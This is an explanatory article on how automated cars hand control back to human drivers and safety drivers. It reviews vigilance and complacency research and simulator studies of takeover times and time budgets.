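# Takeover requests and safety drivers in automated driving

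## How an automated car hands control to a person

In automated driving, hardware and software steer a car and control its speed for minutes or hours at a time. Most such systems work only on certain roads, in certain weather, and with working sensors. Many designs therefore rely on a person, the human fallback, to intervene when the automation fails. The change from machine to person can begin with a takeover request, which is a signal for the driver to resume control. It can also begin without a signal, when the machine makes a mistake that the person has to notice.

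A driver might be reading an article on the dashboard screen while her car drives itself along a motorway. Roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings that the system needs. The screen goes blank, a chime sounds, and she gets a message to take the wheel. She looks up, sees the cones, takes hold of the wheel and steers into the open lane. She had no duty to watch the road until the chime, which meant that the system could not continue and she had to act immediately.

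A company developing cars that can run with nobody in the driver's seat pays test operators to sit there until the software is good enough. An operator might be in a prototype on a city street at night, after an evening in which it has made no mistakes. A pedestrian then steps into the road, and the software fails to recognise her as a person in the car's path. No chime sounds, because the system has not detected its own error. The operator has to see the pedestrian, realise that the car is not slowing, and brake. An Uber operator was in roughly this position in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test vehicle struck and killed a woman crossing the road.

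Both people have to "take over", but the driver answers a request, while the test operator has to detect a failure that the system does not announce, so a finding about one situation may not apply to the other. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the "levels" of automation, calls the ability to respond to such a prompt "receptivity". It distinguishes this from monitoring, which is the continuing work of watching the road or the system in case something goes wrong. The standard gives the example of someone who becomes aware of a ringing telephone without having monitored it. The driver reading on the motorway has to be receptive, while the test operator has to monitor for as long as the car is moving.

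### Who watches the road, and who acts on failure

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by the roles the person and the system are designed to have. Takeovers matter mainly at Levels 2 and 3, and in tests of cars designed for Level 4.

| | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Acting on a failure or limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2, partial automation | System | Driver, at all times | Driver, at once, warned or not |
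| Level 3, conditional automation | System | System | Driver, after a takeover request |
| Level 4, high automation | System | System | System |
| Level 4 prototype on test | System | System, with a safety driver supervising | Safety driver, where the system errs |

A Level 2 system keeps the car in its lane and maintains its speed and following distance, but it recognises only some of what happens on the road. The driver has to notice the rest and constantly judge whether the system is working properly. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a lay explanation of the standard, gives the rule of thumb that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving.

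At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within its limits and checks whether it is about to leave them. The driver may do something else, such as read or use a phone, but must stay awake, in the seat and able to respond to a takeover request. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after issuing one. Britain's official test for a self-driving vehicle sets the boundary at the same level. In the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a vehicle counts as driving itself when no one is controlling it or needs to monitor it.

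A Level 3 driver must also react to obvious mechanical failures, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, even if the system issues no request. The standard does not require the driver to notice faults that are not apparent and do not affect the driving, such as the glass falling out of a door mirror.

At Level 4 the person is a passenger and may sleep. A Level 4 car may still sound an alert as the motorway ends, to prompt the passenger to drive the rest of the way. SAE International does not count that as a request to intervene, because the car will stop safely by itself if the passenger ignores the alert.

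These levels describe what a design assumes about people, which may not match what they do. The manufacturer assigns the level, and it can't be measured on a test track. Under the standard, a driver who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still the car's fallback, and the car is still at Level 3. Testing whether the assumption holds requires evidence about real drivers, which the level doesn't provide.

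The same convention explains the odd position of the safety driver, a person employed to supervise an automated vehicle under test and intervene when it errs. SAE International holds that a prototype designed to reach Level 4 is Level 4 during road tests, and that it is incorrect to call it Level 2 because a test driver supervises it. This is a reasonable way to label software, but it can mislead as a description of the person's work. The safety driver watches the road and the system and corrects errors without waiting for a warning, which is very close to what a driver must do at Level 2 under the standard. "Level 4" in a company's announcement therefore describes the capability the vehicle is meant to reach, and is no reason to think that the safety driver currently has less to do.

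### From the signal to steady driving

What happens between a chime and a car under human control? Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, divide the driver's part into perception, processing, choice of a response, the return of hands and feet to the controls, and the action itself. With the cue and the aftermath added, a takeover has seven steps:

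1. **The cue.** The system issues a request by sound, light or vibration, or a hazard comes into view.
2. **Eyes to the road.** The driver drops the non-driving task and looks up. Experimenters sometimes time this step separately, as a gaze response time or an eyes-on-road time.
3. **Understanding.** The driver works out where the car is, what is around it and why the system cannot continue.
4. **Choice of action.** Braking, steering round an obstacle, changing lanes and simply driving on are all possible answers, and the right one depends on the traffic.
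5. **Hands and feet to the controls.** Researchers call the result motor readiness.
6. **First input.** The driver turns the wheel or presses the brake on purpose.
7. **Stabilisation.** The driver settles the car at a suitable speed and in a suitable lane, and from then on is driving normally.

Real takeovers are less orderly than the list. A startled driver may grab the wheel by reflex before understanding the situation, so hands on the wheel are weak evidence that the driver understands it.

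Takeover time is the time from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate steering, braking or button press. It ends before the driver has stabilised the car. The international standard ISO 21959 ends the interval at "the start of manual driving", and Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, found that researchers interpret this phrase in two ways. Some end the measurement at the first physical sign that the driver has returned to the controls, such as hands on the wheel or a press of the button that activates manual driving. Others wait for a conscious input, typically a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues use the second, stricter interpretation, while Zhang and colleagues accept a button press as well as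 steering and braking. A reported takeover time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which action ended the measurement.

The time budget is the time from the takeover request to the collision or system limit. The limit may be, for example, a stationary car in the lane or the point where the lane markings stop. Researchers conventionally calculate the budget as if the car kept its speed and lane after the request, so a system that slows the car while waiting for the driver gives more time than the calculated budget.

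Seconds are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into distance. At 45 mph a car covers about 20 metres every second:

20 m/s × 5 s = 100 m

A request with a 5-second budget therefore comes about 100 metres before the obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver's first input comes after 3 seconds, when the car has gone 60 metres and has 40 left. Firm braking at 6 m/s² stops the car in about 33 metres, roughly 7 metres short of the obstacle. If the driver responded half a second later, the car would hit it.

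The 2 seconds that remained are as important as the 3 that the driver used. Liang and colleagues build them into the design by writing the time budget as a sum:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the extra time an engineer includes in the time budget, before any request goes out, so that the driver can still do something useful after touching the controls. If the budget only equals the takeover time, the driver's hands reach the wheel at the moment of impact. The buffer is calculated the same way as the time left over after a takeover, but the engineer chooses it in advance rather than measuring it afterward. To set the total budget, the engineer also has to predict how long the particular driver will need to take over in the current traffic.

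Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver controls the car after intervening. Researchers judge it from the driver's first input onwards, using measures such as crashes, peak acceleration, lane keeping and mirror checks. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators of takeover outcomes. A takeover can do well on one indicator and badly on another. For example, a common measure is the minimum time to collision, which is how close the car came to hitting something, in seconds. Braking hard can increase this value, which suggests a safer takeover, but it is unpleasant for everyone in the car and risky if another vehicle is close behind. A fast takeover can also be a poor one, as when a driver swerves within a second without checking the next lane.

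### When nobody takes over

A minimal risk manoeuvre is an automatic action that brings the car to a safer state when the driver ignores a takeover request, misreads it or can't respond. In the simplest version, the car brakes to a controlled stop in its own lane and turns on its hazard lights. A more capable system moves the car to the hard shoulder first. A car stopped in a live motorway lane is still a hazard, but a smaller one than a moving car that nobody is driving.

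Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 4 system must be able to reach a stable, stopped condition by itself whenever it needs to. A Level 3 system may manage this in some circumstances, such as when the road has a clear shoulder, but it cannot guarantee it in all of them, so the design still needs a person. SAE International also describes a cruder backup, called a failure mitigation strategy, in which the vehicle may stop in its path if a Level 3 driver does not respond for a prolonged period after a takeover request. The standard does not require this feature.

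In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary of the text, the rules treat features that need a fallback user separately from those that do not. For features that need one, the system must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If the user is missing or fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", which should mean that it stops.

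### When no request comes

A silent failure changes the sequence from its first step, because the person has to spot the cue in an ordinary street scene without an alert. The person must then judge the machine as well as the road, which a driver in an ordinary car never has to do. If a prototype is 60 metres from a pedestrian and has not yet braked, it may have failed to detect her, or it may be about to brake. At 45 mph, the car travels 20 metres for every second the person waits to find out. Taking over at every doubt is safer, but it interrupts the behaviour that the company put the car on the road to observe.

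Takeover time is also measured differently when there is no request. It runs from the start of the critical event, and someone has to decide when that was. It could be when a pedestrian became visible or when a properly working automated system would have started to brake, which may be seconds later. Even with a request, the starting point can be unclear. Zhang and colleagues left out studies in which the hazard and the request appeared at different moments, because no one could tell which of them the drivers had responded to. Without a request, there is also no set time budget. The person has only the time between the first visible sign of the hazard and the collision, and does not know that this time has started.

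For a silent failure, the share of supervisors who intervene in time is more informative than the speed of those who intervene. Average takeover time leaves out the worst outcome, because a supervisor who never notices the failure has no takeover time. A minimal risk manoeuvre doesn't help either, because the system begins one only after it detects a fault, a limit or an unanswered request. Unless a separate device such as automatic emergency braking catches the error, the person watching is the only safeguard.

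## Why people monitor reliable automation poorly

When a system fails silently, the outcome depends on the person watching it. Doubts about how well people can do this are older than automated cars. During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of monitoring research written with tank crews in mind, traces the laboratory study of vigilance back to his experiments.

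### Watching for rare events

Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one every second, and to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one movement in 100, while io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour. The task is easy for a few minutes, but the sessions lasted up to two hours.

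*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this decline over time the vigilance decrement. Later experimenters have found it in many other tasks, usually with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

The people watching Mackworth's clock missed more of the skips as time went on, but they did not stop seeing them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) seems to overstate this result when it cites Mackworth for the claim that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. How much the decline matters depends on how many signals the watchers were already missing. If a watcher catches 85% of signals at the start and 75% later, the misses rise from 15% to 25%, an increase of two-thirds.

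Mackworth also tried several ways of preventing the decline. A 30-minute break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. In another version, people waited for a telephone message while they watched. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the message came, urging them to try harder. He told a third group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals, but this warning had no effect.

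Hancock argues that experimenters create the vigilance decrement by imposing an artificial watch on people who have no stake in it. Consistent with this, one study of people inspecting mammograms for cancer found no loss of sensitivity over time. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe Hancock's objection in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* and reply that the decline also appears in military surveillance and in realistic studies of automated driving. Real stakes may therefore reduce the decline, but they don't reliably remove it.

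For automation, the rarity of the signals may matter more than the length of the watch. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, and those who start with rare signals keep doing worse even after signals become more frequent. Making a machine more reliable therefore makes its remaining failures harder for a supervisor to catch. Automated cars can also err far less often than signals appeared in psychologists' experiments. A prototype that averages 30 mph and errs once every 1,000 miles gives its supervisor one signal every 33 hours, while Mackworth's volunteers had at least two dozen an hour.

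### Out of the loop

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemical plants, where an operator supervises an automatic controller and takes over when something goes wrong. Her central irony is that a company installs the controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A safety driver waiting to see whether the car will brake has the same difficulty.

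Researchers describe someone who supervises a process without controlling it as "out of the loop". Such a person lacks, among other things, current knowledge of the process. An operator running a plant by hand gradually builds up a picture of what it is doing and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge noted that operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once, without that preparation, has very little information to act on. A driver who looks up from a phone may see the stationary lorry ahead but not know about the motorcycle that has been beside her rear wheel for the last minute.

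This knowledge may return much faster in a car than in a control room. Louw (2017), in *The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, took simulator drivers progressively further out of the loop by obscuring the road with fog and giving some of them another task. Once the view cleared, the differences in where they looked disappeared within three seconds, although that is most of a 5-second time budget. The drivers who had been furthest out of the loop still took longest to resume control in critical events, but they controlled the car no worse afterwards.

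Operators who only monitor also lose practised control. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that an expert who only monitors will become more like the novice, because timing and fine adjustment fade without use. The expert then has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and requires more skill than usual. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice. Skill loss is probably a smaller worry for today's drivers, most of whom still drive themselves regularly, than for people who learn to drive in cars that rarely need them. Bainbridge had the same concern about later generations of plant supervisors, who, unlike the first, would not have been manual operators.

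Her advice on fast failures is the most relevant to cars. She concluded that when a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, a lane-keeping system that steers steadily against the pull of a deflating tyre keeps the car straight, so the driver misses the usual clue.

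### The complacency experiments

NASA's aviation incident-reporting system used "complacency" to mean self-satisfaction that can lead to a lack of vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested whether a machine's track record could produce complacency.

In a simple flight simulation, 24 adults tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected any faults. Each 10-minute block had 16 faults. When the computer missed one, the participant had 10 seconds to spot it and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks. They also told them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

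The computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for one group of participants, and 9 of 16 for another. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels. Participants whose computer alternated soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose computer's reliability stayed constant caught far fewer. The researchers switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability groups improved, but they still caught fewer faults than the others.

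People monitored the constant computer poorly whether it caught 14 faults or 9, and the researchers were surprised to find no significant difference between the two. So the experiment shows that constant reliability can make people monitor worse, but not that higher reliability makes them monitor worse still. With 24 people divided among the conditions, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

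Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented results of this kind as the first empirical evidence that automation-induced complacency affects performance. They also found that when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey likewise say that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Vigilance research therefore applies more than complacency research to a safety driver who only watches the road. A tablet for logging the car's behaviour, or a phone within reach, gives that driver a competing task.

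Critics of the concept of complacency can point to the word "unjustified" in NASA's definition. A missed failure does not prove that someone was complacent. Nobody with three tasks can watch everything all the time, and a sensible person who looks least often at whatever needs attention least often will sometimes miss a failure by bad luck. To call the monitoring inadequate, a researcher has to say how often a well-calibrated person would have looked, and the definition gives no such standard. Without one, calling the operator complacent only relabels the miss and blames them for it. Parasuraman and colleagues conceded in 1992 that the term was poorly defined.

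I think their experiment is still a reasonable reply. The people with the constant computer and those with the alternating one had the same instructions and, on average, about the same number of failures to catch. The alternating group caught many more of them, and the groups did not differ significantly on the tracking and fuel tasks. So the constant group does not seem to have gained anything by neglecting the gauges. Participants whose computer missed 7 faults every 10 minutes also had no good reason to think checking was a waste of time. This shows that people can monitor less than they should without gaining by it. To determine whether a particular driver did so, an accident investigator would still need a standard for how often to look.

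### Worn out, well calibrated or breaking the rules

A supervisor might miss an error because her attention has faded, because she has reasonably learned that checking rarely finds a problem, or because she is breaking a rule. These causes can look identical to an observer but call for different remedies.

If attention declines over time, the remedy is rest, as in Mackworth's experiment, with shorter shifts and breaks before performance drops. Researchers disagree about why it declines. Some think sustained watching exhausts a limited mental resource, which suggests making the task easier, while others think monotony lets the mind wander, which suggests making it more engaging. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one experiment in which performance did not decline only when the workload was intermediate, but later studies have not always reproduced this.

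The idea that people learn from experience draws on a distinction between sensitivity, how well a watcher can tell a signal from a non-signal, and the criterion, how much evidence the watcher wants before reporting one. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviewed about 75 years of experiments and found that watchers often adopt a stricter criterion as time passes. Whether they also lose sensitivity is disputed, partly because complete lapses of attention can look like lost sensitivity in the statistics. A stricter criterion can be rational, because people often begin a session expecting more signals than there are and then adjust. In a car, a driver whose criterion had become stricter would wait a little longer each time to see whether the software brakes by itself, because it did last time.

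A safety driver back from two weeks' holiday still knows that the car has not made a serious mistake since spring, so rest won't correct inattention that comes from this accurate belief. It might help to make checking more worthwhile, through feedback on missed errors, rewards, or planted test events. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. How much checking is reasonable also differs for the driver and for everyone else. A single glance at the road almost never prevents a crash, but if the driver skips one that would have, the pedestrian suffers most of the harm.

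A safety driver who streams a video on her phone, as police accused the Tempe operator of doing, is breaking a rule by choosing to stop monitoring, which is different from losing attention involuntarily. The obvious remedies for rule-breaking are cameras, supervision and discipline, but these do little for a driver who is looking straight ahead and thinking about something else. A company that treats every lapse as misconduct will tend to keep the shift lengths that produce inattention of this kind.

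The pattern of misses gives some indication of which explanation applies. Misses that build up within a shift and disappear after a break suggest depleted attention. If they build up over months and drop after a visible failure, learning is more likely. Misses that depend on whether anyone is checking the camera footage suggest rule-breaking. The causes also reinforce each other, since a phone is more tempting in a car that never seems to need help. Klein and Feltmate don't expect a single explanation even for the laboratory results.

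### When a better system is less safe

The safety of a supervised car depends on the system and the supervisor together:

uncaught errors per mile = system errors per mile × share of errors the supervisor misses

Take a purely hypothetical system that errs once every 1,000 miles, with a supervisor who misses 1 error in 100. One error then goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. Engineers make the system ten times better, so that it errs once every 10,000 miles. The supervisor now has much less to do and misses 1 error in 5:

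1/10,000 × 1/5 = 1/50,000

The system now makes a tenth as many errors, but the supervisor misses 20 times as large a share of them, so uncaught errors are twice as frequent as before. They would be as frequent as before if the two factors were equal, which in this example means the supervisor would miss 1 error in 10.

| Miles between system errors | Share the supervisor misses | Miles between uncaught errors |
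| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | All | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | All | 1,000,000 |

The last two rows show that the problem has a limit, because a supervisor can at worst miss every error. Once the system errs only once in 100,000 miles, it is as safe with nobody watching as the first version was with a very good supervisor. The danger lies between these two versions, when errors are rare enough that the supervisor stops paying attention but still too frequent for the system to run unsupervised. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar argument that intermediate levels of automation, which need a human monitor, may be more hazardous than the highest levels. It cites Casner, Hutchins and Norman (2016) to explain that people can't stay vigilant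 for long periods.

Nobody has measured whether a supervisor would get worse by a factor of 20 at error rates as low as those in the example. The vigilance experiments suggest that supervisors would get worse, since people miss more signals when signals are rare. Lu and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which found that people cope worse with failures when the degree of automation is higher. But the degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does, not how seldom it fails. The 1992 flight simulation is evidence against the effect, though only over a narrow range of reliability. People missed a similar share of faults with either constant computer, so the better computer left fewer faults uncorrected. Another reason to expect the missed share to rise, unrelated to attention, is that engineers tend to fix the common, obvious errors first, and the ones that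 remain may be harder for a person to recognise in time.

A company could easily overlook the deterioration. In the example, the first supervisor intervenes about once every 1,010 miles and the second about once every 12,500, so by that measure the car looks twelve times better. Part of that apparent improvement comes from errors the supervisor missed. To count the missed errors too, the company would have to search its recordings. At one error every 10,000 miles, it would need half a million miles of driving to collect 50 errors.

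## How many seconds drivers need to take over

A driver whose only job is to answer takeover requests can ignore the road until a request comes, if it comes early enough. The warning time the driver needs determines how far ahead the car must detect situations it can't handle. At 120 km/h a car covers about 33 metres a second, so a 7-second time budget requires sensors that can recognise a blocked lane 233 metres away.

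### Five seconds or seven

*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared two time budgets for taking over, in an experiment that many later researchers have built on. The researchers put 32 BMW employees, with an average age of about 28, in a motion simulator with a complete car body and a 180-degree view. The simulated car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. The researchers told participants that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it asked them to take over. They also gave participants a visually demanding task, on a tablet or on a screen in the centre console, and displayed a running score to keep them interested.

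After an average of 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon appeared on the instrument panel. At the same moment, the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane, revealing crashed cars in the lane ahead. Half the participants had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck, and the others had 7. The middle lane was free, but they had to look to find out. A separate group of 17 people came upon the same crash while driving manually, without a tone. After exclusions, 28 people remained in the automated groups and 13 among the manual drivers.

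The researchers timed when each driver looked away from the task, looked at the road, touched the wheel and made a first deliberate input. On average, drivers in the 7-second group did all of these later. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues give the average takeover times as 2.10 and 2.89 seconds.

| Average for each group | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
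| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| First input of either kind | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Time left after the first input | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Peak acceleration | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with the longer budget spent about 0.8 of their 2 extra seconds before touching the controls and kept the other 1.2 for the manoeuvre. More of them steered round the crash, and fewer braked. Gold and colleagues interpret braking in this scene as a sign that the driver was short of time, since a driver who knew that the middle lane was empty could move into it. In the 5-second group, three people could not cope with the time they had and came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a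 collision.

Gold and colleagues conclude that drivers with a shorter time budget respond faster but generally worse. Their evidence for this is mixed. Drivers given 5 seconds checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders less often than those given 7, and braked more often, but the difference in peak acceleration was far from statistically significant. The difference between distracted and manual drivers was much clearer. Distracted drivers with a 7-second budget had about 4.1 seconds left after their first input. Manual drivers with 5 seconds reacted after about 1.2 and had 3.8 left, excluding one person who moved before the crash was visible. The distracted drivers' peak acceleration was about twice as high even though they had slightly more time for the manoeuvre, so lack of time can't fully explain the difference. They probably also knew less about the traffic around them, but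 the comparison is rough because there were so few manual drivers.

The drivers who had 7 seconds still did worse than those who had been driving all along, so this experiment did not establish that 7 seconds is enough. Researchers nevertheless used 7 seconds as a standard time budget in many later experiments.

### When there is no hurry

Many takeovers will be routine, such as when a car hands over because its planned motorway exit is coming up. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton on these transfers. Twenty-six people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph with nothing in their way, both with and without a distracting task, and got takeover requests at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The distracting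 task made them slower. At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

Eriksson and Stanton advised designers to plan for the whole range of drivers, since an average gives little information about the slow ones. They also advised against copying time budgets from emergency experiments into routine driving. A driver who gets 7 seconds' notice of a motorway exit may swerve or brake harshly, as if avoiding a crash, and endanger the people behind.

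The driver who took 25.7 seconds was given no reason to hurry and may not have needed that long. The same person might have responded to a stationary lorry in 3 seconds.

### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues collected 129 studies, nearly all from 2015 to 2018, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

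The longest and shortest average times come from very different tasks. In the experiment with the longest average, drivers saw a one-minute countdown. In one of the fastest, people took 0.87 seconds to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared. The overall average of 2.72 seconds gives every condition equal weight, however many people took part, so it partly reflects which experiments researchers chose to run.

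Comparisons within the same experiment are more informative, because the other circumstances stay the same. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences across studies:

| Change in circumstances | Change in average takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Longer rather than shorter time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hands | +1.33 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, rather than no task | +0.29 s |
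| Takeover request rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Eyes closed rather than alert with no task (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby (few studies) | +0.49 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate (few studies) | −0.54 s |
| Sound rather than a visual-only request (few studies) | −1.41 s |
| Vibration rather than a visual-only request (few studies) | −1.41 s |

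"Few" here means five studies or fewer. The result for sound is still plausible, since a driver looking at a phone can easily miss a light on the dashboard.

The effect of handheld devices suggests that freeing the hands can take a driver longer than getting mentally ready. In related work, Zhang and colleagues found that moving the arms back to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the request. They recommend banning handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible. Gold's experiment found no significant difference between the tablet and the fixed screen, but its 28 participants may have been too few to reveal one. Across the studies, tasks that required a lot of thought but didn't occupy the eyes had no significant effect.

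Age made no clear difference to takeover time, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers have slower reflexes, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may also be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't strictly have to. Results varied between experiments. In one reviewed by Liang and colleagues, older people who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger people took 3.61. Another in the same review found no significant age difference, and traffic had a larger effect than age. Young drivers in that experiment with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 in dense traffic.

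In experiments that tested driving both with and without a takeover request, the request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster. Across all 520 conditions in the meta-analysis, however, the raw average was slower with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds). This is probably because experiments without requests mostly studied Level 2 driving, in which participants were already watching the road. Only 34 of the 520 conditions had no request, so the meta-analysis offers little evidence on how quickly people notice a failure that comes without a warning. It offers no evidence on how often they miss one.

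To separate these influences, Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the conditions together. The model estimates a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for its reference case, an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request, a visual task on a fixed screen and no traffic to consider. Putting the task on a handheld device raises the estimate to 2.71 seconds, and adding traffic instead raises it to 2.58. Making the situation less urgent has the largest effect, raising the estimate to 3.43.

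### Time taken and time needed

Zhang and colleagues explain why drivers take longer to take over when they have more time by drawing on Summala's work on braking in ordinary cars, which separates a driver's ability to act quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver who sees a crash 5 seconds away acts as soon as she can. With 15 seconds, she may check her mirrors, adjust her seat and watch the traffic before taking over. Her takeover is slower but probably better.

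An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, also found that drivers took longer to take over when they had larger time budgets. For the most common budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, average takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds. The increase eventually stops. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, the average rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 2.98 with 7 seconds and 3.47 with 11, then fell to 3.08 with 15. Some experiments have found almost no effect. For example, Huang and Pitts measured 1.75 seconds with a 4-second budget and 1.79 with a 7-second one.

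This makes takeover times an unreliable guide to the budget. Suppose that engineers give drivers 7 seconds, observe that they respond in 3, and cut the budget to 5. If drivers now respond in about 2 seconds, that doesn't show the cut was safe, because they may have gained the second by skipping the mirror check. Engineers can make the opposite mistake if they start from Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver, who took 26 seconds. If they provide 26 seconds, some drivers will take longer still.

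A better method is to test several time budgets and find the point at which more time stops improving the takeover. Reviewers who looked at outcomes this way disagree. According to Zhang and colleagues, reviewers of 11 studies in 2015 judged anything under 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, while reviewers of 17 studies in 2017 considered 10 seconds adequate. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and list 11 experiments whose recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds.

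In 8 of the 11 experiments listed, the researchers recommended the longest time budget they had tried, or more, which weakens the recommendations. Those who compared 4 and 7 seconds recommended 7, those who compared 4 and 8 recommended 8, and Wu and colleagues, who went up to 15, recommended 15. These results show that the shorter budgets were worse, but they can't show where the improvement ends. Wan and Wu tested six budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable, which is better evidence that the benefit levels off.

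A very long budget has drawbacks too. Drivers may treat a request as a false alarm if they look up and see no reason for it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that outcomes first improve and then get worse as the budget grows. They also argue against a fixed budget, preferring the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. When they subtracted the takeover times from the recommended budgets in their list, the buffer averaged 6 seconds, compared with 2.65 seconds for the takeover itself. If those recommendations are sound, most of a good budget comes after the driver has touched the controls.

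For *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), Liang, Calvert and van Lint had 57 people each take over nine times in a simulator at 100 km/h, with three levels of traffic and three levels of a memory task. The time budget was always 7 seconds. In denser traffic, drivers braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision and felt more rushed, so the same budget suited a busy road less well than an empty one. The researchers report that safety and comfort were best with buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds.

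That result is less useful for design than it sounds. Every driver had 7 seconds to take over, and the buffer was whatever time they did not use, so a driver with a 5.5-second buffer had responded in 1.5 seconds. Those drivers may have done well because they had more time left, or because they were more alert or skilful, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to give slow drivers an extra second to find out what effect it has. Drivers' stated preferences are another clue. After each takeover, they reported how much more or less time they would have liked, and the buffers they preferred were fairly stable across the different levels of traffic and mental load.

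### The slowest drivers

Zhang and colleagues report an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation describes how 520 group averages differ from one another, not how individual drivers differ. It could understate the spread among drivers, because averaging over a group hides its slow members. It could also overstate it, because pooling red stop signs with one-minute countdowns adds variation unrelated to individual drivers. So although 7 seconds is almost three standard deviations above the average, these figures don't show that it is enough for practically everyone.

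The spread among drivers has to be measured within a single condition. In 28 conditions that Liang and colleagues list from three experiments, the standard deviation among drivers ranged from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds. The times are also lopsided, because nobody can respond in much less than half a second but a few people take very long. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has roughly this shape.

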